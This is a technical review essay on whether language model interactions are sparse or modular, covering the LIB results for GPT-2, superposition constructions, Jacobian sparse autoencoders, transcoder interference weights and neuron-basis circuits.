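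Density also doesn't settle whether GPT-2 is modular. Bushnaq and colleagues said they could identify no modules, but the search they used had mostly failed its own control. The evidence that GPT-2's interactions are dense in the LIB basis is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are not modular. To test the second claim, researchers would need to score GPT-2's graph with both unchanged and logarithmic weights, over a range of resolutions, and compare the results with those for graphs with shuffled edges between each pair of layers.

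## Would independent circuits in superposition look dense in every rotated basis?

Bushnaq and colleagues favour the explanation that language models have more features than dimensions. If so, no ordinary basis can separate the features, no matter how much text is used to estimate the basis or how the graph is scored.

They had known of this possibility, and that superposition might occur in only some parts of a layer, but first tested the simpler assumption of an ordinary basis. After the method failed on language models, they speculated that this assumption was the reason. Lucius Bushnaq later wrote, in the comments on the summary post he and his colleagues published, that his best guess was that sparse, overcomplete representations really exist.

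Having more features than dimensions doesn't automatically make an interaction graph dense. A small example shows when it does.

### Three circuits in a plane

Take a layer with two dimensions, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be three directions of length 1 in it, 120 degrees apart. Each direction belongs to a *circuit*, a small computation within the network. Circuit t measures the signal along eₜ and, if it is positive, writes it along the same direction in the next layer:

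y = Σₜ eₜ · ReLU(eₜ·x)

Exactly one circuit is active on any input, so x is e₁, e₂ or e₃, each a third of the time. If x is e₁, the first ReLU receives 1 and the other two receive −½ and output 0, so the network's output is e₁. The circuits never affect one another, so a graph with the three features as nodes has three separate edges and a modularity score Q of 0.67.

LIB can use only two directions per layer. When circuit t is active, the Jacobian is eₜeₜᵀ, which keeps the part of a signal along eₜ and removes the rest. The averaged table M is therefore

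M = ⅓ (e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ) = ½ I

where I is the identity matrix. Every direction has the same average effect, so LIB has no reason to prefer one. The covariance table of the activations is also ½ I, so whitening only rescales everything equally, and we can ignore it here.

Suppose we use the same pair of perpendicular axes in both layers. If the active circuit's direction is at an angle θ to the first axis, the Jacobian has cos²θ and sin²θ on the diagonal and cosθ·sinθ in both places off it. The root mean square over the three circuits is √(3/8) ≈ 0.61 on the diagonal and √(1/8) ≈ 0.35 off it, whatever the angle of the axes. All four possible edges are therefore present, and Q falls to 0.13.

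Using different axes in the two layers does not reduce the off-diagonal entries. If the axes differ by an angle δ, these entries become √(1/8 + ¼ sin²δ), which is smallest when δ is zero. At 45 degrees all four entries are 0.5, and at 90 degrees the two layers use the same axes in swapped order.

LIB's edge weights also multiply each derivative by the activation, but this doesn't remove any edges either. A circuit leaves an edge unused only if its direction is perpendicular to the edge's input or output axis. In a plane, each axis is perpendicular to at most one of the three directions, so at least one of the three circuits always uses the edge.

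More text would not help, as it might with near-equal eigenvalues, because here there is no good basis to find.

### The switching matters, not just the number of features

Without the ReLUs, the same three directions give a sparse graph. The layer then computes

y = Σₜ eₜ (eₜ·x) = 1.5x

In matched axes it has two separate edges, and Q is 0.5. Each edge carries parts of several features, even though the two edges look like two modules. If the first axis lies along e₁, for example, its edge carries all of e₁ and half of each of e₂ and e₃, with their signs reversed.

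The same happens in any linear layer, because LIB always reduces the layer's graph to parallel lines. A linear layer with 768 dimensions and 10,000 features would appear as at most 768 separate modules, most of them mixtures of many features. Superposition can therefore make a graph look too sparse as well as too dense.

The graph in the example is dense because the ReLUs switch circuits on and off. The Jacobian therefore depends on the input, and no single pair of rotations makes all the Jacobians diagonal. This can also happen without superposition, as in the earlier example of a layer that outputs the larger of x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

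This distinction limits what the best-known argument for superposition can show. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. GPT-2 small has only 768, so some sharing of dimensions is practically unavoidable. But a model could store its tokens this way and still process them with nearly linear layers, and LIB would untangle those layers into mixtures. Superposition would explain GPT-2's dense graph only if the model also computes different things with different features.

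### How many circuits fit into one network?

A network that computes in superposition performs more separate computations than it has neurons, though only a few on any one input. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a network with d neurons per layer can imitate sparse circuits of logic gates about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, if some layers correct errors.

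*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. Bushnaq and Mendel argued that the number of small networks that fit into a large one grows with the large network's number of weights, not neurons. Their calculation underestimated how errors build up from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected it with a different design.

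In the repaired version, the large network has D neurons per layer and contains T circuits with d neurons per layer each. Together the circuits have more neurons than the network (Td > D), but at most z circuits are active at once. The design has three parts:

1. Copy each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, chosen so that neurons from two different circuits share at most one of them.
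2. Set the network's weight matrix to the sum of the circuits' weight matrices, each spread over its own copies.
3. Recover the value of a circuit neuron by averaging its copies, so that interference at one copy does little damage.

The main source of error is a detour through inactive circuits. An active circuit leaks a little signal into inactive circuits that share some of its neurons. In the next layer, these inactive circuits pass the signal back to the active ones as noise. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit is about

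√((l − 1) · z · T · d²/D²)

where l is the number of the layer. Keeping even the worst errors small limits T to roughly D²/(z²d²), again apart from logarithmic factors. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D, so computing with features is far more expensive than storing them.

With D = 1,000 and d = 4, giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 250 circuits. The formula suggests up to 62,500 if only one circuit is active at a time, but it holds for very wide networks and ignores constant factors. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) reports a test at this size with hand-written weights. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own angle in successive layers, but only when a switch was on.

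The network could not run even 557 circuits reliably. With one circuit active, the average circuit was more accurate than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations, but all 557 were only for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed this test at the first rotation. Large enough errors switched on neurons that should have stayed off, which added more noise. According to a comment on the post, the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. A network this size could then hold fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without superposition. The limit grows with the square of the network's width.

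The same network shows how dense a graph of separate modules can look. Each circuit had four neurons per layer, and each of those had six copies. If every neuron in a circuit feeds every neuron of that circuit in the next layer, one circuit uses (4 × 6)² = 576 of the million possible edges between two layers. Together, the 557 circuits use about 27% of the edges, allowing for edges that serve more than one circuit. GPT-2 needed 5% to 20% of its edges. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 27% counts non-zero weights, while the GPT-2 figure counts edges that the model needs to keep its performance. But with one circuit active, the toy network needs only about 0.06% of its edges. A different basis might reduce the 27%, but none could give every circuit its own directions, because that would take 2,228 directions, more than a layer has.

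### Does superposition fit the theory behind LIB?

A commenter on the summary post saw a tension between superposition and the theory of degeneracy behind LIB, because the weights would need fewer directions than there are weights, while the activations would need more directions than there are dimensions. The commenter didn't think this was a contradiction, but thought it would require a special and perhaps fragile match between the network and its data.

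The three circuits in the plane have both properties. Each of the three ReLUs has two input weights, for six in total. On the three inputs that occur, the output depends only on how strongly each ReLU responds to its own direction. Three combinations of weights therefore matter, one for each circuit, and the other three are free. The circuits have perpendicular directions in the six-dimensional weight space, even though the activation plane can't contain three perpendicular directions.

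LIB's assumption that activations and derivatives are independent hides this. In this layer they are completely dependent, because the active feature determines which ReLU is on. Their separate averages are both multiples of the identity, which under LIB's assumption implies that all six weights matter. The full theory would correctly count three effective parameters among the input weights, so superposition is more a problem for the independence assumption than for the theory itself.

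The commenter's worry about fragility also holds in this example. If circuits 1 and 2 are both active, x is e₁ + e₂. Each of their ReLUs then receives ½ instead of 1, and the output is half as large as it should be. The inputs e₁ and e₁ + e₂ together span the plane, so both weights of the first ReLU now matter. If every pair of circuits is sometimes active together, all six weights matter and no freedom is left. If such pairs are very rare, the extra weights affect the average loss only slightly, and the finite-ε version of the theory could still count them as free.

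Bushnaq and Mendel concluded from their construction that a network can have more features than dimensions, but not more distinct operations than parameters. Specifying an operation takes some information, and the parameters can hold only a limited amount. In their construction, the network's parameters are the sum of the circuits' parameters, which suggests looking for modules by decomposing the weights instead of the activations.

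### Is GPT-2 such a network?

These examples prove that a network of independent modules can look dense in every rotated basis. A network performing a single tangled computation would look dense too, so the examples do not show that GPT-2 consists of independent modules. If both kinds of network were equally likely to produce the LIB result, it would not be evidence for either.

The contrast with the toy networks fits the paper's explanation. LIB found sparse interactions in a modular addition network, which uses its few frequencies on every input. These fit easily into 128 dimensions, so the network has little need for superposition. LIB failed on language models, which have to deal with a vast number of topics, only a few of which come up in any one text. But language models also differ from the toy networks in size, depth and task, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

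Pure superposition would make the graph even denser than the one the team found. Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions contains thousands of equally important circuits with random directions, and only one is active at a time. An off-diagonal edge is 58% as strong as a diagonal one, as in the two-dimensional case, but each direction has 767 off-diagonal edges. With so many edges of nearly equal weight, keeping only 20% would cut each circuit's output to about a fifth. Removing a similar share of GPT-2's edges raised its loss by 0.1. Either its circuits differ greatly in importance and share some directions, or the model can tolerate one severely weakened layer at a time.

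In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq also gave some direct evidence on the number of circuits, from very early results on splitting the weights of models like GPT-2 small into rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. A layer rarely had more of these pieces than neurons, far below the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. This could still fit his explanation of the LIB result, because an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but reads from only 768 dimensions. A layer with 2,000 pieces would have fewer pieces than neurons but far too many for an ordinary basis to give each its own direction.

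Even if the circuits outnumber the dimensions, they may not be independent. The same post suggests that a model that stores "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" could use shared neurons for everything that ends in "Paris". This sharing would help explain how models memorise so much even though independent circuits take up a lot of capacity. It would also connect facts that we might expect to find in separate modules.

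Trained networks may also differ from the constructions in other ways. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, but it also describes dense circuits in a toy model that has to compute the logical AND of many pairs of inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than in their design. They regard the low activity as a side effect of their design, because a pair of neurons can suppress noise even when both are on. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays at 1 for any x above 1. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that small trained networks connected each circuit to only a few neurons when she added noise to the inputs, as interference from earlier layers would, but not when she left the noise out.

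The hand-written rotation network would make a good control for LIB because researchers know all of its circuits. If LIB and the Leiden algorithm found no modules in it, that would confirm the method cannot distinguish a network with superposed modules from a network that has none.

Testing GPT-2 itself is harder. The test needs one set of features that stays the same for all inputs and can outnumber the dimensions. With a basis fitted to a single input, GPT-2 would always appear to need only a few edges on that input, because the singular vectors of a single Jacobian make the interactions as sparse as possible even in a random network. Even the correct features would not give a perfectly clean graph. According to a preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), when two layers store features in superposition, the weights between the features overlap too, which creates "interference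 weights" between unrelated features.

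## Are interactions sparser between sparse autoencoder features?

If superposition makes GPT-2's graph dense in every ordinary basis, interactions should be sparser between features that outnumber the dimensions of the activation space. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn such features, but the connections between them are still dense, so Farnik and colleagues designed *Jacobian SAEs*, which learn sparse features and sparse connections together.

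### Two autoencoders around one MLP

A Jacobian SAE is a pair of autoencoders, one for the input of an MLP and one for its output. In each, an encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature coefficients, and a decoder turns the list back into activations. Both autoencoders keep only the k largest coefficients at each position in a text and set the others to zero, a rule called TopK. In most experiments k was 32.

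If x is the MLP's input, y its output, and x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions, training minimises

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

MSE is the mean squared error. Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output coefficient i with respect to input coefficient j, where the output coefficients come from decoding the input coefficients, running the MLP and encoding the result. The weight λ sets how heavily interactions count relative to reconstruction. At λ = 0 the pair is two ordinary SAEs.

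The penalty uses absolute values because squares would favour spreading an interaction over many edges. A squared penalty would be ten times as large for one entry of 1 as for ten entries of 0.1 combined. Absolute values penalise the two cases equally and push small entries toward zero as strongly as large ones.

For the largest model that Farnik and colleagues studied, each sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features, so the full Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries per token. Only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries between active features can differ from zero, because the calculation leaves out input features that TopK has switched off, and switched-off output features stay at zero when the input changes slightly. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for these entries by hand. Using it, they trained a pair of sparse autoencoders on the smallest model in 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for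 one ordinary sparse autoencoder.

TopK produces the billions of zeros, so the evidence about the network is how many of the remaining 1,024 entries are close to zero.

### How much sparser do the connections become?

Farnik and colleagues trained their autoencoders on three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They measured the share of the 1,024 entries that exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01, averaged over ten million tokens. The penalty made this share much smaller than in ordinary SAEs, though they show the reduction in charts and give no single percentage for it.

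With λ at about 0.5 for the largest model and about 1 for the smallest, the language model's loss on reconstructed activations was only slightly higher than with ordinary SAEs. Larger values made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output autoencoder, and the team did not establish why. The features remained about as easy for a language model to describe as ordinary SAE features.

A penalty on size could make every entry smaller, which would also push entries below a fixed threshold. To check this, the team compared different norms of the Jacobian in one layer of the smallest model. The norms that depend on all entries fell, while those that depend mostly on the largest entries stayed about the same. Uniform shrinking would have lowered all the norms by the same proportion, so most of the change was a real increase in sparsity.

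One of the strongest connections in the 410-million-parameter model links two features that both activate on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. The MLP seems to pass this information on largely unchanged. Other strongly connected pairs were also generally interpretable, but the team warned that such pairs are difficult to interpret properly.

Derivatives describe only the effects of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large ones. They subtracted 1 from an active input coefficient (median value 2.5) and recorded the change in an active output coefficient. In 97.7% of ten million pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Of 10,000 sampled pairs, 88% had a straight-line relationship and another 10% had a line with a jump. So for a given input, a small derivative between two active features nearly always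 means a small effect.

These results do not show that the Jacobian SAE graph is sparser than the LIB graph. The LIB figures count the edges that GPT-2 needs over a whole dataset, whereas the Jacobian SAE figures count large entries for one token at a time. Many small entries can also add up, so counting entries above a threshold cannot replace edge ablation. The Jacobian SAE method also covers only one MLP at a time, while the LIB graph was dense in attention as well. To extend the method to a full MLP block, Fillingham and colleagues had to change the model by replacing layer normalisation, which makes every output depend on every input, with a function that acts on each number separately.

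### Trained networks and random networks

To test whether the sparse connections reflect something the models learned, Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers with randomly re-initialised weights. Trained networks always had substantially sparser Jacobians than random ones, and the penalty produced a much larger relative improvement in them.

A random network has learned nothing, so any sparsity the method finds in it must come from the method's training objective, the text or the architecture. The additional sparsity in trained networks depends on what they learned. This counts against the simplest form of the dense-interdependence reading, in which an MLP's connections are as dense as those of a random network whatever features are chosen.

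Without the penalty, however, trained networks had only a small advantage. This could be because the MLP has sparse structure that ordinary SAE features are poorly aligned with, and the penalty corrects the alignment. Alternatively, ordinary SAE features may already be close to the ones the model uses, which interact densely, and the penalty replaces them with less accurate features that interact more sparsely. The larger improvement in trained networks supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second, because trained activations may have regularities that allow an autoencoder to describe them in more ways.

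The control has two further limits. It counts entries above fixed thresholds, so differences in the overall magnitude of the Jacobians could contribute to the gap. Random weights are also a weak baseline, because a trained network whose features all depended on one another might still have a sparser Jacobian than a random one.

### Could the training create the sparse edges?

With enough features, any function has a sparse graph. Suppose one autoencoder has a separate feature for every input in the dataset, and another has one for every output. Each input feature then connects to exactly one output feature. This graph is as sparse as possible and gets a high modularity score, but it is only a lookup table and would look the same for a random network. Real SAEs have far fewer features than there are inputs, but they can partly do the same thing, for example by splitting a general feature with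 ten effects into ten specific features with one effect each.

Finding interpretable features does not remove this worry. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder based on example texts, then used each description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted ones. The scores for trained and random transformers were often similar, particularly in the larger models. They fell to about chance only when the researchers gave the transformer a new random vector each time a token appeared.

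One possible reason is that language itself is sparse. Most words are absent from most texts, and a random network can preserve this pattern well enough for an autoencoder to recover it. In a toy example, Heap and colleagues squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions, passed them through a random MLP and still recovered three sparse signals.

Features in the later layers of trained models did become more abstract, responding to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few. A feature can therefore get a high description score even if it only detects which word is present. Heap and colleagues tested features, not the edges between them, so their result does not contradict the control for Jacobian SAEs, which did distinguish trained from random networks. But it does mean that when two features are easy to describe, this is weak evidence that the edge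 between them belongs to a learned computation.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that a replication by Drori found that circuits in transformers trained with mostly zero weights, though small and interpretable, can misrepresent what the model computes.

### Features near the cutoff

The TopK rule causes a separate problem. An autoencoder gives every feature a score, and a feature just below the cutoff has a coefficient of zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49. If a change in the previous layer raises the lowest score by 0.02, that feature's coefficient goes from zero to 0.51 and the middle feature's drops from 0.50 to zero. An *attribution graph*, which uses derivatives to predict how features affect one another, predicts no change because the derivatives hold the original selection fixed.

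Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens on five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in coefficients, on average. Reducing a coefficient by only a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

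Li proposed a *margin graph*, which adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then applies TopK again. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median prediction error from 0.739 to 0.121 when a feature was zeroed, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

These figures can be consistent with the 97.7% agreement for Jacobian SAEs, because that test covered only pairs of features that were already active, one pair at a time. In the smallest model, about 2.1% of pairs had a derivative near zero but still showed a large change, typically because the output feature became inactive. If each of 32 active output features independently had a 2.1% chance of becoming inactive, at least one would do so about half the time. Nearly all individual edges can therefore be accurate even though many interventions change which features are active.

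The jumps come largely from the autoencoder, not the language model. When Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into the model, the margin graph predicted the effect on subject–verb agreement less accurately than the ordinary graph. The features that entered or left changed the activations more than the model did. In one pair of SAEs that used ReLU instead of TopK, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, because their coefficients rise gradually from zero.

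So the edges in a TopK graph depend partly on where the cutoff falls, and also on the random starting point of training. Li found that when each training run keeps only its own selected features, a graph transferred from one run to another loses much of its content, and that the lost part lies on features just below the cutoff. Li tested ordinary SAEs, so it is unknown whether the Jacobian penalty makes the selection more or less stable. An account of GPT-2's modules would have to hold across training runs, which is easy to test by comparing runs.

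### Sparse for one prompt, dense for all prompts

Many feature graphs use *transcoders* instead of pairs of SAEs. A transcoder is a wide network with sparse activations that learns to imitate an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j is a product:

effect = aᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature, dᵢ is the direction it writes to, and eⱼ is the direction the later feature reads from. The activation depends on the input, but the term in brackets, called the *virtual weight*, does not.

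A graph for one prompt is sparse because most activations are zero, and an inactive feature has no outgoing edges. The same is true of SAE features. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on the consistency of language model circuits, a 26-layer Gemma model had 425,984 SAE features, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 (3% to 7%) received a non-zero score on any one example. The score compared a prompt with an altered version, so features with the same activation in both scored zero.

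Virtual weights are almost never zero, because superposition creates interference weights between unrelated features, and together these can outweigh the genuine weights. Suppose 16,384 earlier features write in random directions in 768 dimensions, and a later feature has ten genuine inputs with weights of 0.5. The squares of the genuine weights add up to 2.5. A random weight has an average square of 1/768, so the squares of the interference weights add up to about 21. Interference then makes up nearly 90% of the total squared weight.

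On a single input, however, the genuine weights outweigh the interference. If 32 earlier features are equally active and three of them are genuine inputs, the squares of the genuine weights add up to 0.75 and those of the interference weights to about 0.04. This is a practical reason to study one prompt at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their main motivation for using attribution graphs. But a module is supposed to be a lasting part of the network, and a graph for one prompt cannot show whether its groups persist across prompts.

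Turner and colleagues measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the outputs favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It presumably exists because all the model's connections must pass through 256 dimensions.

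They then ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's output and removed the weakest. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% comprised about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues concluded that the model is still dense in this basis.

The percentages resemble those for LIB, where GPT-2 needed 5% to 20% of its edges to keep its loss within 0.1. The comparison is loose because the models differ greatly in size and LIB's edges already include the activations. It still shows that switching to an overcomplete set of features and discarding the interference does not necessarily produce a sparse graph for all inputs.

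With a better ranking, it might be possible to remove more weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which weights to keep. On the toy model of Olah, Turner and Conerly, it separated out the interference so well that the pruned model had a lower loss than the intact one. Turner and colleagues doubt that ranking is the main obstacle in their own model, because nearly half of a random sample of weights lowered the loss on average. But most of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%, though removing many weights together could do more damage than one would expect from these figures.

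### Weighting connections by co-activation

Another way to reduce interference is to count a connection only when both features are active. One such measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j by an average over the data:

TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

The second factor is the average activation of the earlier feature, weighted toward inputs where the later feature is strongly active. If two features are never active together, the value of their connection is zero, however large the virtual weight.

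TWERA depends on the texts used to compute it. For example, a connection might have a virtual weight of 0.2, an earlier feature whose activation is 5 whenever it is on, and a later feature that is either off or at a fixed strength. If the earlier feature is on in 80% of the cases where the later one is, TWERA is 0.8. In other texts the share might be 10%, which gives a TWERA of 0.1 for the same network and features. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Circuit Insights* and note that TWERA values often differ substantially from the virtual weights.

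The measure also misses suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives the connection a value of zero even though it may be important.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoided using the dataset by treating only unusually large virtual weights as meaningful, for example those more than three standard deviations from the average. With 16,384 normally distributed random weights, about 44 would pass this threshold by chance. They therefore also checked whether the tokens identified from the weights activate the feature. The check works for features that respond to particular words but not for those that depend on context.

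Weighting by co-activation also creates a problem for measuring modularity. Features for recipes tend to occur together, as do features for legal texts. Even if all virtual weights were random, multiplying them by co-activation would produce heavier edges within topics than between them. A clustering algorithm could then find clear modules that reflect the dataset rather than the network's computation.

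Co-activation in real text is very uneven. In the 410-million-parameter model, Farnik and colleagues recorded how often each pair of features was active together in 10,000 documents. The median count among the recorded pairs was 6 and the mean was 119, so a minority of pairs accounted for most of the co-activations. If every token instead activated 32 of the 65,536 features at random on each side, about 91% of all possible pairs would occur in ten million tokens, roughly equally often.

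### Has anyone found modules among the features?

No one appears to have published a modularity score for an interaction graph of SAE or transcoder features together with a score for a random control. Researchers have shown that such interactions can be sparse for individual inputs, but not that they are modular.

Several studies have found groups of features that activate together. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied the Leiden algorithm to SAE features from two models of gene activity in cells. In the first layer of one model, the algorithm found six groups, including one for cell division and one for immune signalling. The paper argues that random co-activation would not give such distinct groups. But features can activate together without affecting each other, so these groups may not be modules of the computation.

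*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) compares the two kinds of graph on a biology textbook. Its co-occurrence graph recovers the book's chapters and subchapters, which shows how easily such a graph reflects the text's organisation. The paper also uses a transcoder to graph how features in one layer of a Gemma model support features in the next. Even for a single sentence, with features unrelated to biology removed, the results can be too dense to read, so the paper merges related features into larger nodes to make the graphs readable.

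The closest available substitute for the missing score is for attention heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads if at least one of three communication channels between them passes a selection step. The largest connected part has 133 heads and 717 links. One run of a clustering algorithm divided this part into five groups, with a modularity (Q) of 0.283. Across ten runs, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285.

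Such scores are about what chance would produce. An approximate formula that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral derived for random graphs gives 0.27 for 717 links among 133 nodes. The formula ignores the different strengths of the links and the order of the layers, so a conclusive test would require comparing the actual graph with a shuffled version of it. There are also signs of real structure, since the ten runs gave similar groups and all five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, were in the same group every time.

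A proper test on features could start from Jacobian SAEs, since they give the sparsest connections. Researchers would combine the edges over many texts, calculate Q, and compare it with Q after shuffling the derivatives among pairs of features while leaving the co-activation counts unchanged. The shuffling would preserve groups that came only from the topics of the texts but break up those that came from the MLP's weights. Repeating the test on a re-initialised network would show whether the groups depend on what the model learned, and repeating it on a second training run of the autoencoders would show whether they are stable.

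## Do neurons and parameter components show sparser structure?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn their features from activations, so some of the structure they show may come from their own training. Researchers have also looked for sparse structure in MLP hidden neurons, which need no extra training, and in small pieces of the weight matrices.

### Circuits made of neurons

In a transformer MLP, one weight matrix turns the incoming activations into a longer list of numbers, an activation function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix turns the result back into a list of the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the hidden neurons.

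Earlier comparisons with SAE features often used the MLP's outputs, which don't each pass through an activation function, instead of its hidden neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the hidden neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied subject–verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had found that fewer than 100 SAE features were enough to explain most of the performance on this task of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model.

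For each of four kinds of sentence, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and kept only the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They set all other neurons to their average activations and measured, on 40 new pairs, how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. This share, the circuit's *faithfulness*, is 1 if the preference is as strong as in the intact model and 0 if it is no stronger than with every neuron set to its average.

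Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features when the team ranked nodes by integrated gradients. This difference disappeared when the team used relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies each activation by a derivative but treats the nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights, as constants. With RelP, about 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters. *RelP* (2025) reports that the method also made neuron circuits in Pythia-70M more faithful.

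The ranking matters for LIB because edge ablation makes a network look too dense if the edges are ranked poorly. In Llama, a better ranking alone made neurons look as sparse as SAE features. When Arora and colleagues ranked edges between neurons, RelP again did better than integrated gradients, which LIB uses for its edge weights.

However, a circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to get faithfulness above 80%. The paper puts this at 10% of the candidates, although it also says that 1,000 neurons have at most 500,000 possible edges per example, which would make it 20%. In the LIB basis, GPT-2 needed 5% to 20% of its edges, or about 40 to 150 per direction, but the two tests differ in almost every respect besides the basis.

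The team also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. The team picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. These groups look like modules, but the team formed them by meaning, not by how strongly the neurons interact.

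### A circuit of 18 neurons

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. It has ten neurons at the position of the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the intact model, the log probability of the right verb exceeded that of the wrong verb by 3.48 on average. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered this difference to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Replacing them with activations from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number, such as "keys" instead of "key", changed the difference to −2.29, which is 83% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48, the value for the other sentence.

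The head passes on the subject's number along a single direction, and intervening on its other 255 directions had almost no effect. One would expect this kind of narrow connection between modules. But Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and don't consider it the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The experiment also doesn't test whether the 18 neurons take part in unrelated computations, which would make them a path through the network rather than a module.

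The circuit became sparser during training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of its training steps, at first with a more diffuse set of neurons. Most of the ten training runs of Pythia-410M showed the same pattern, although in two runs the circuits grew again when the loss spiked. This fits the idea that training continues to simplify a solution after it works. It is weak evidence about modularity, because a circuit can lose neurons without becoming more separate from the rest of the network.

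### Transcoder features that are really neurons

If hidden neurons are natural parts of the computation, transcoders might rediscover them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if the directions it reads from and writes to both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

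In the late layers of four Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of all features but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest shares in the largest model. In early layers, their share of activations was close to zero.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. For one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. When each had a million, only 22,000 appeared in both, and about half of these were neuron features. Most of the additional features therefore depended on the starting point.

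The researchers also measured how similar the transcoder's Jacobian was to the real MLP's, on a scale where 1 means identical up to overall size. The whole transcoder scored only about 0.3. The features that match neurons scored about the same on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. In an interaction graph, edges from features that don't match neurons may therefore be poor evidence of how the model responds to small changes.

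Neurons are not always better units than transcoder features, though. Neurons were about as easy to interpret when only their strongest activations were considered, but over a wider range of activations they responded to several unrelated things. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, but they found almost no such neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, whereas the transcoder had cleaner "red" features that combined two to four neurons. Some features may therefore be in superposition even among the hidden neurons.

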